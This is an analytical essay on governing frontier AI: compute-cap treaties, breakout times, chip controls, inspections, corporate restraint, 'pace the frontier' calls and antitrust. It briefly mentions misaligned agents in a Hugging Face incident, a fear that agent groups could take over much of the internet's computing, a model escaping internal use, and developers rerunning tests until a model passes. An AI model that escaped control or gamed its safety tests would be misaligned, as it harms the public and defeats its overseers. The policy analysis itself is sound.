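The compute thresholds in published proposals differ by up to a factor of 10,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in the data centre. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. The draft would let their owners keep running them but not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

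Countries have accepted limits that required them to give up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Deleting an AI model would be harder to verify than scrapping a ship, because an undeclared copy may survive.

A cap on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows who has the chips to exceed it. MIRI's draft would therefore ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would thus be too slow to exceed the cap in a practical amount of time.

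Better algorithms would undermine both limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in about four years, and someone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in two years. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more effective or much cheaper. MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but cites as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it.

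Limits on algorithm research may be hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers can do it in any office. Scher and colleagues reply that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer whistleblowers asylum. These measures would work best on people governments already know about, and less well against a state that trained a new group in secret. The staff estimate also excludes AI systems that do research themselves.

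The draft does not adequately cover automated AI research. It concentrates on training and lets permitted models keep running, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem clearly capable of speeding up AI development much. Anthropic has since told investors that it has met its own threshold for automated research, so a treaty drafted now would also have to limit what models do on permitted chips. That is harder to check than a training run, because the chips do much the same work whether a model is writing software for a customer or designing its successor.

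A treaty could ban particular AI capabilities, much as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. That wording works for lasers because nobody builds such a weapon by accident, but it would work less well for AI because developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training.

The conditional treaty would instead halt development only once a model proves dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think would be too late. Governments would then have to control every computer that can run the model as well as every cluster that can train another. By then there would also be more chips in the world and perhaps more secret data centres. However, governments may refuse to halt development until they see the danger, and agreeing on a trigger in advance would save months or years of negotiation at that point.

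A trigger saves that time only if nobody can dispute that it has gone off. A high score on a biology exam does not prove that a model can help a novice make a weapon. Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to show that a model is safe. Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the threshold, because many test results will be ambiguous. An ambiguous result lets development continue if governments must prove danger, but stops it if developers must prove safety.

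### How fast a party could break out

Breakout time is how long a party that leaves an agreement, or secretly breaks it, needs to gain a decisive advantage. The other parties have to notice and respond within that time.

Suppose a decisive model takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and a party has 200,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40% of an H100's top speed. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 3.75 × 10⁷ seconds, or 434 days. Ten times as many chips would finish it in 43 days.

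In the worst case, the run starts just after an inspection and inspectors don't find it until the next one. If governments need 30 days to confirm a finding and act on it, the interval between inspections must be at least 30 days shorter than the run. The last column of the table shows what happens if better algorithms then cut the compute needed to a third.

| Chips | Length of run | Longest interval between inspections | Length of run a year later |
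|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 434 days | 404 days | 145 days |
| 500,000 | 174 days | 144 days | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 87 days | 57 days | 29 days |
| 2,000,000 | 43 days | 13 days | 14 days |
| 4,000,000 | 22 days | No interval is short enough | 7 days |

Yearly inspections would be enough for a party with 200,000 chips, but a party with 2 million would need one about every two weeks. A year later, even daily inspections of a party with 1 million chips would leave less than 30 days to respond.

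Negotiators can also choose how much warning they want and calculate the chip limit from that. To make the run last at least 180 days, they would have to limit each party to about 480,000 of these chips, and a year later to about 160,000. If the 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy in 2025 were all as fast as the chips in the example and could work together, they would finish the run in about six days. A limit on total chips could therefore guarantee a long warning only if the United States gave up most of its stock.

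MIRI's draft agreement lets countries keep their chips and relies on continuous monitoring. Periodic visits could not enforce its ban, since 100,000 H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Its authors acknowledge that keeping the chips leaves breakout times short. If countries dismantled both their chips and their chip factories, a party might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors think strong monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the rules can make up for the shorter breakout times, and that the world would lose too much by giving up the AI it already uses.

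These figures cover only one training run. A party would also need time to test its methods beforehand and to use the model afterwards, so breakout would take longer. But if it had kept a model already trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and could continue training it, 200,000 chips would need only another 145 days. The biggest uncertainty is the figure of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because nobody knows how much compute would give a country a decisive advantage, or whether any amount would.

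### Who must join before it starts

A country that restrains its developers before its rivals do falls behind, so a treaty usually binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. It has never taken effect because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by only eleven countries, provided they accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, and it took effect in 1989.

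An AI treaty could use a share of the world's compute in the same way, but a share alone would not be enough. If the United States had 60% of the chips, China 15% and everyone else 25%, a two-thirds rule would let the treaty take effect without China. American developers would then face limits with no assurance that their main foreign rivals did too. The drafters could require that both countries join, in addition to the two-thirds share. This would give each country a veto, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little if either stayed out.

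MIRI's draft has no article on entry into force, though several of its deadlines run from that date. MIRI expects the United States and China to start the agreement and bring in other countries. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone elsewhere would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint pause. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and a chip treaty could use a similar arrangement.

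Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could start with a smaller group, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply of chips. Other countries would join to get access. They could not stockpile enough chips to stay outside for long, since each generation soon falls behind the next. Belfield expects China to be left out at first and accepts that it may see the agreement as hostile. He replies that export controls already denied China advanced chips, and that his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This reply is weaker now than when he wrote it in 2024, because the United States has since approved some sales without requiring safety rules in return, and Chinese developers are moving to domestic chips.

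The Montreal Protocol shows how trade rules can draw countries into a treaty. Its members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them. From the early 1990s, a fund also covered poorer members' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could easily use similar trade rules. MIRI's draft, for example, would by default bar sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty. A fund could likewise pay for poorer countries to use monitored data centres.

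The comparison with the ozone treaty fails for the countries leading in AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, and some expected to profit from the change. A country that believes the first superintelligence will decide the balance of power has no substitute to switch to, and no fund could compensate it for giving up its lead. Cheating on the ozone treaty also did damage in proportion to its size, and it left traces in the air, which a secret training run would not. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

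### Who inspects, and who settles a dispute

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries enforce them and help poorer countries share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Critics say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear technology in 1957, when the IAEA began, and that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that inspectors can monitor the hardware.

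The IAEA's history suggests that an inspection system can take decades to develop. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspectors, who now monitor more than 700 facilities. At first, inspectors mainly checked what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

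Limiting AI development differs from limiting nuclear weapons in two important ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and does not oblige them to accept the same inspections as other countries, while a limit on frontier AI would have to bind the leaders first. Enriching uranium for a bomb also takes time and special equipment, but an operator can switch a data centre from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software.

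Without inspections, a country can secretly break an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 with no means of verification, and a country that suspected a breach could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention, but it expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets, as Belfield recounts. AI developers would have the same motive to oppose inspections.

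The Soviet case is probably too pessimistic a guide to limits on large training runs, because it is easier to disguise a weapons laboratory as a vaccine factory than to disguise 200,000 chips as something else. It is a better guide to a ban on AI research, because research needs only people and modest equipment.

MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for disputes. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the complaint, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. For a party with 2 million chips, even this procedure would use up a week of the 43 days.

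The weak point of MIRI's draft is that its council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and by keeping inspectors at declared sites permanently. A country that blocked an inspection would also look guilty. But the draft would be stronger with the Convention's rule.

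### What answers a breach

Under Belfield's scheme, a country that breaks the rules stops receiving advanced chips. This penalty has little effect at first, because the country keeps the chips it already has. Losing next year's deliveries would not deter a party that could finish the example run in 43 days. The penalty works better against a country that slowly weakens its regulation than against one that is breaking out.

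MIRI's draft goes further. It starts with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort it lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft treats countries outside the treaty the same way.

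It is hard to believe that China or the United States would tolerate the bombing of its data centres because it had once agreed to allow it. The authors reply that states would consider attacking anyway, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and easier to limit. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without any treaty that allowed it. But Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

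MAIM relies entirely on the measure that MIRI proposes as a fallback. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so the state would disable the project before it was finished. In the earlier penalty example, a developer got 10 for rushing alone and 8 for holding back when its rival did too. If sabotage would leave a developer that rushed with nothing, any chance of sabotage above 20% makes holding back the better choice, as long as the rival also holds back.

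Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a standoff in which states can sabotage each other's AI projects may be the default if governments reach no agreement. States could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, then move on to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The standoff can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

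*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies. Only missiles would then make the threat of attack credible, and a small dispute could become a war. The line that triggers an attack is also vague. AI improves gradually, with no event as obvious as a nuclear missile landing, so a nervous government could attack too early or wait too long.

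Defenders of MAIM can reply that the alternative is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a national crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. The same reasoning counts against Belfield's fourth institution, in which the United States and its allies would pool their largest training runs. Belfield expects such a project to look less threatening than a purely American one, but models it on the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which might not reassure China.

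A treaty and the threat of sabotage could support each other. Inspections would let each side see the other's projects, which MAIM requires, and a numerical limit would provide a clearer signal than a guess about who is pulling ahead.

### Tightening, leaving and ending

The parties need a quick way to tighten the limits as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold between conferences. The head of the treaty's technical body could therefore lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Miotti and Wasil would have all parties meet at least once a year to review the limits in their proposed agreement.

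Another useful clause in the Montreal Protocol lets two thirds of its members vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's council amend it, so the United States and China could rewrite it for everyone else. Other countries might accept a rule that let those two tighten the limits but required a wider vote to relax them.

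The withdrawal clause is the hardest to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Three months would be long enough for a party with 2 million chips to complete the example run twice. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, which would allow eight runs, so the other parties' protection has to come from the conditions placed on the departing country. It must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence.

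A country determined to leave would probably ignore that duty, and a cautious one might refuse to join because of it. Scher and colleagues mention arrangements that would not depend on the departing country's cooperation. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, new chips could need expiring licences from several countries, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that would seize them after a withdrawal. Each arrangement would slow breakout but give foreign governments power over a country's computers.

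The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting the limits once researchers have spent years reliably solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree on what makes superintelligence safe. It also acknowledges that the treaty could end sooner, because a government that suspected a secret project but could not prove it might decide that leaving and racing was safer than waiting.

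## Choosing and combining the levers

A company's directors can stop a training run in a day, while two governments may need years to agree on a treaty. Anyone choosing between the levers therefore has to ask how quickly each works, as well as who can apply it, whom it reaches, whether anyone would notice a breach and what the consequences would be. The table covers these questions and also gives each lever's main side effect. It splits compute regulation into rules for domestic developers and controls on chip exports because they affect different companies.

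| | Testing and reporting rules at home | Chip export controls | Corporate governance | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Legislatures where developers operate or sell | The United States, with a few allies | Directors, founders and voting shareholders | The United States and China together |
| Whom it reaches | Large developers in that market | Foreign buyers of advanced chips | One company | Developers in every member country |
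| Would anyone notice a breach? | Mostly if the developer reports it | Sometimes, and late | Insiders might | Not reliably yet |
| Cost of a breach | From minutes of revenue to the loss of the EU market | Lost supplies and prosecution | Usually just criticism | None so far |
| Time to work | Months to years | Months for chips, years for chipmaking machines | A day | Years |
| Main side effect | Developers keep some products off the market | China has more reason to make its own chips | Founders become hard to remove | Governments gain power over each other's computers |

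California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed rules for developers, and Illinois's law covers anyone who operates a frontier model there, wherever they are based. Regulators still depend mostly on developers' own reports. California's largest fine equals only minutes of a leading developer's revenue, while the European Commission can take a model off the market. The EU could not fine developers until a year after their duties began, and Illinois's audits start only in 2028. Meta kept a model from European customers in 2024 because it found the rules unpredictable.

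The United States can restrict sales by foreign companies such as TSMC because they use American technology, but export controls do not limit American developers. Officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Smugglers risk prosecution, and a blacklisted buyer can lose its supplies. A refusal to sell by Nvidia affects a buyer much sooner than one by ASML, and either gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

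Directors can act immediately, but only at their own company. Engineers and embedded evaluators may notice a broken promise that outsiders would miss. Anthropic faced no penalty when it dropped its pledge to pause, although California can fine a developer that violates its own published framework. The share structure that protects Anthropic from its investors also makes its founders very hard to outvote.

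A limit on frontier AI would need both the United States and China to take part, since MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Each government would have to hold its own developers to the limit. Inspectors have no complete register of chips, no broad agreement on AI sets a penalty, and the IAEA took more than a decade to produce its standard inspection agreement. Some proposals to stop a country from leaving a treaty would let foreign governments disable its chips.

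### A leading developer's model fails its tests

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rivals when its new model fails the company's own safety tests. Corporate governance is the first lever to use, because people outside the company may not know about the failure and the directors can hold the model back the same day. They should also restrict its use inside the company, where it could still escape or help to build a successor.

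With a three-month lead, the developer can still release first if repairs take six weeks, but it will be two months behind if they take five months. If each month of lead brings in an extra $1 billion of sales, as assumed earlier, using up the whole lead would cost $3 billion. Further delay could cost more, because existing customers may start to leave.

Anthropic says it has given up a lead of about this size. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a leading developer can survive months of restraint.

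The directors need outside help before the three months run out. An evaluator who has seen the failed test makes it harder for the company to lower its standard quietly. A law that requires rivals to run similar tests makes them less likely to overtake the company by skipping the tests.

Restraint will fail if the people who want to release the model can repeat the test until the model passes, or rewrite the threshold. It can also fail as it did at OpenAI in 2023, when staff with valuable shares sided with the chief executive. A board can guard against both by deciding in advance who may overturn a failed test, and by telling employees its reasons as soon as it delays a release.

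### A government wants tests before large training runs

Before a training run, a developer can't test the new model, but it can test its previous one, check its own security, predict what the new model will be able to do and choose points during the run at which to stop and test again. A government that wants every developer on its territory to take these steps should start with a compute threshold, because developers know the size of a run in advance.

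If a rule required developers to pause training for a test after every 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer with 20,000 H100s would stop about every two weeks, but one with 200,000 would have to stop every day and a half. Setting the stopping points as a share of the planned training run would avoid this.

The threshold needs a second trigger for companies whose individual training runs fall below it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated, based on its own policy framework, covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A law could use the spending figure alone, without the revenue or model-size conditions, to cover companies that spend heavily but have little to sell and train only smaller models. Cloud providers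 should also report large rentals of computing power, so that a developer can't avoid the rule by failing to report.

The penalty for a missed test matters most. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future (damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries). That would be a poor way to punish a missed test, because officials would have to prove how dangerous an untested model was. Officials could much more easily check whether a developer had filed its results, so the law could forbid the run until the developer files them.

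A developer could avoid the rule by training abroad. Applying the law to every model sold in the country would remove most of the benefit of moving, but it would miss models that a company used only internally. Developers could also game the rule by running easy tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

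### Two rival states that would each slow down

Two states have an assurance problem when each would slow down if the other did, and in that case negotiators should go first. In the earlier example, each state had to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would hold back before it would do the same. Inspections could lower that threshold to one-half if they warned a deceived state early enough to reduce its loss. Two states that each put the chance at 60% would then hold back instead of racing.

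The talks therefore depend on checks on compute. Before either state limits anything, the two could exchange lists of their large data centres and let inspectors compare the lists with sales records. Each would learn how honest the other was without giving up much. They would also need domestic laws that bind their developers, and a working channel for reporting incidents so that neither state mistakes an accident for cheating.

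Hidden chips could defeat the agreement. A party with 2 million chips could finish the decisive run in the earlier example in 43 days, which may be less time than governments need to detect it and respond. One state might also cheat even if it trusted the other, so negotiators should include penalties in case they have misjudged the other side. The agreement is hypothetical for now, because neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow down.

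### Where the levers help and hinder each other

Chip records are useful for both domestic rules and treaties. Regulators can use them to see which companies can train large models, and foreign inspectors can use them to know how many chips to look for. Export controls already produce some of these records. But the operator of a Chinese data centre has little reason to give accurate information to a government that might use it to cut off supplies, and an owner of smuggled chips has even less. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date, although this would reward smugglers.

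Denying China chips can also harm the talks. China threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said that Xi's team now had to negotiate "night and day" before the December summit to prevent further controls, which would leave less time for AI safety. In Shenzhen, the two leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, so the rule has not ended the talks. The United States could also offer to relax its controls in return for safety limits. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want Congress to write stricter controls into the year-end defence bill, which would make it harder to offer this.

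Laws that enforce company promises can weaken those promises, because a developer has less reason to write an ambitious framework if a state can fine it for falling short. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use.

Licensing large training runs would create two further problems. It could favour the biggest companies, which can most easily pay for lawyers and tests and may help write the rules. Exempting small companies would reduce the cost to start-ups, but a start-up would lose the exemption just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. Licensing would also let officials favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei has thought hard about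 controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Making officials go to court, as Anthropic's draft does, would limit abuse but slow the response to a real emergency. A compromise would let an agency stop a run for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

### The calls to pace the frontier

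Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

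Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also backed it as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for starting early because companies and governments could not build the means to cooperate in the middle of a crisis. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of asking Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. A company that stops alone faces market pressure, which the second criticism leaves out, though several of the signatories could at least have delayed their own models.

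Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers could now learn a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

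Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that AI needed to be paced and made the same promise on evaluators. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed a variation within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

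Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument is more convincing for harms to the customer, such as a model deleting their files, than for harms to other people, such as a model helping a stranger build a weapon.

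Since then the companies have made more progress on evaluators than on pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held safety talks in September, but these seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than slowing down together, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has its own reasons to hurry. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core plan is AI that improves itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI.

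On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. However quickly AI learned to build AI, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

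A wait of this kind would slow development significantly only if the time needed to build each generation shrank from many months to weeks. It is also hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court sees a joint slowdown as a plain limit on output, a safety justification is unlikely to make it legal.

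Two developers that agreed not to start a large training run before June would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. They would be safer if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable, even if both then released models later. Lawfare concludes that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most exposed to antitrust law. A conditional commitment is risky too, because if a developer offers to stop when its rivals do and they accept, a court could treat the result as an agreement to produce less.

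Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust risk safety agreements carry. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law already protects such agreements. But a shared safety standard can also keep companies from doing more than it requires. Clubic reports that European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions more than the law required. Developers that agree on a minimum set of tests should therefore leave each other free to do more.

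Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies would write the rules for everyone. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks. This is consistent with Amodei's request if those talks did not cover pace.

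The companies have several possible routes:

- They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. ProMarket notes that officials answered such requests quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, though a favourable answer does not rule out a later case. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.
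- The two antitrust agencies can issue new guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began work on a replacement in February 2026. A 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats is a useful model, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates.
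- Congress can pass an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would not cover an agreement to slow down.
- Congress can set the pace itself. Developers that each obey a 60-day wait don't need an agreement with one another.

Setting the pace by law is the cleanest solution because a law also binds developers that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. But passing a law takes time, and companies that want to act sooner could start by asking the Justice Department about a short, specific plan.

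### The case against slowing down

Some opponents reject a slowdown even if the law allows it. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel and said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

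Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay gives up a fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Counting the deaths in a catastrophe would strengthen the case for delay. But people who die waiting for a cure would not share in the later benefits, and nobody can measure how much a year of safety work would lower the risk.

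Competition from China is the hardest objection to answer. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he thinks the United States leads by no more than that, so Chinese developers could catch up if they kept going. He wants stricter chip controls to prevent this, but they may make it harder to reach the agreement with China that he proposes as the third step.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant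 country and company joined it.
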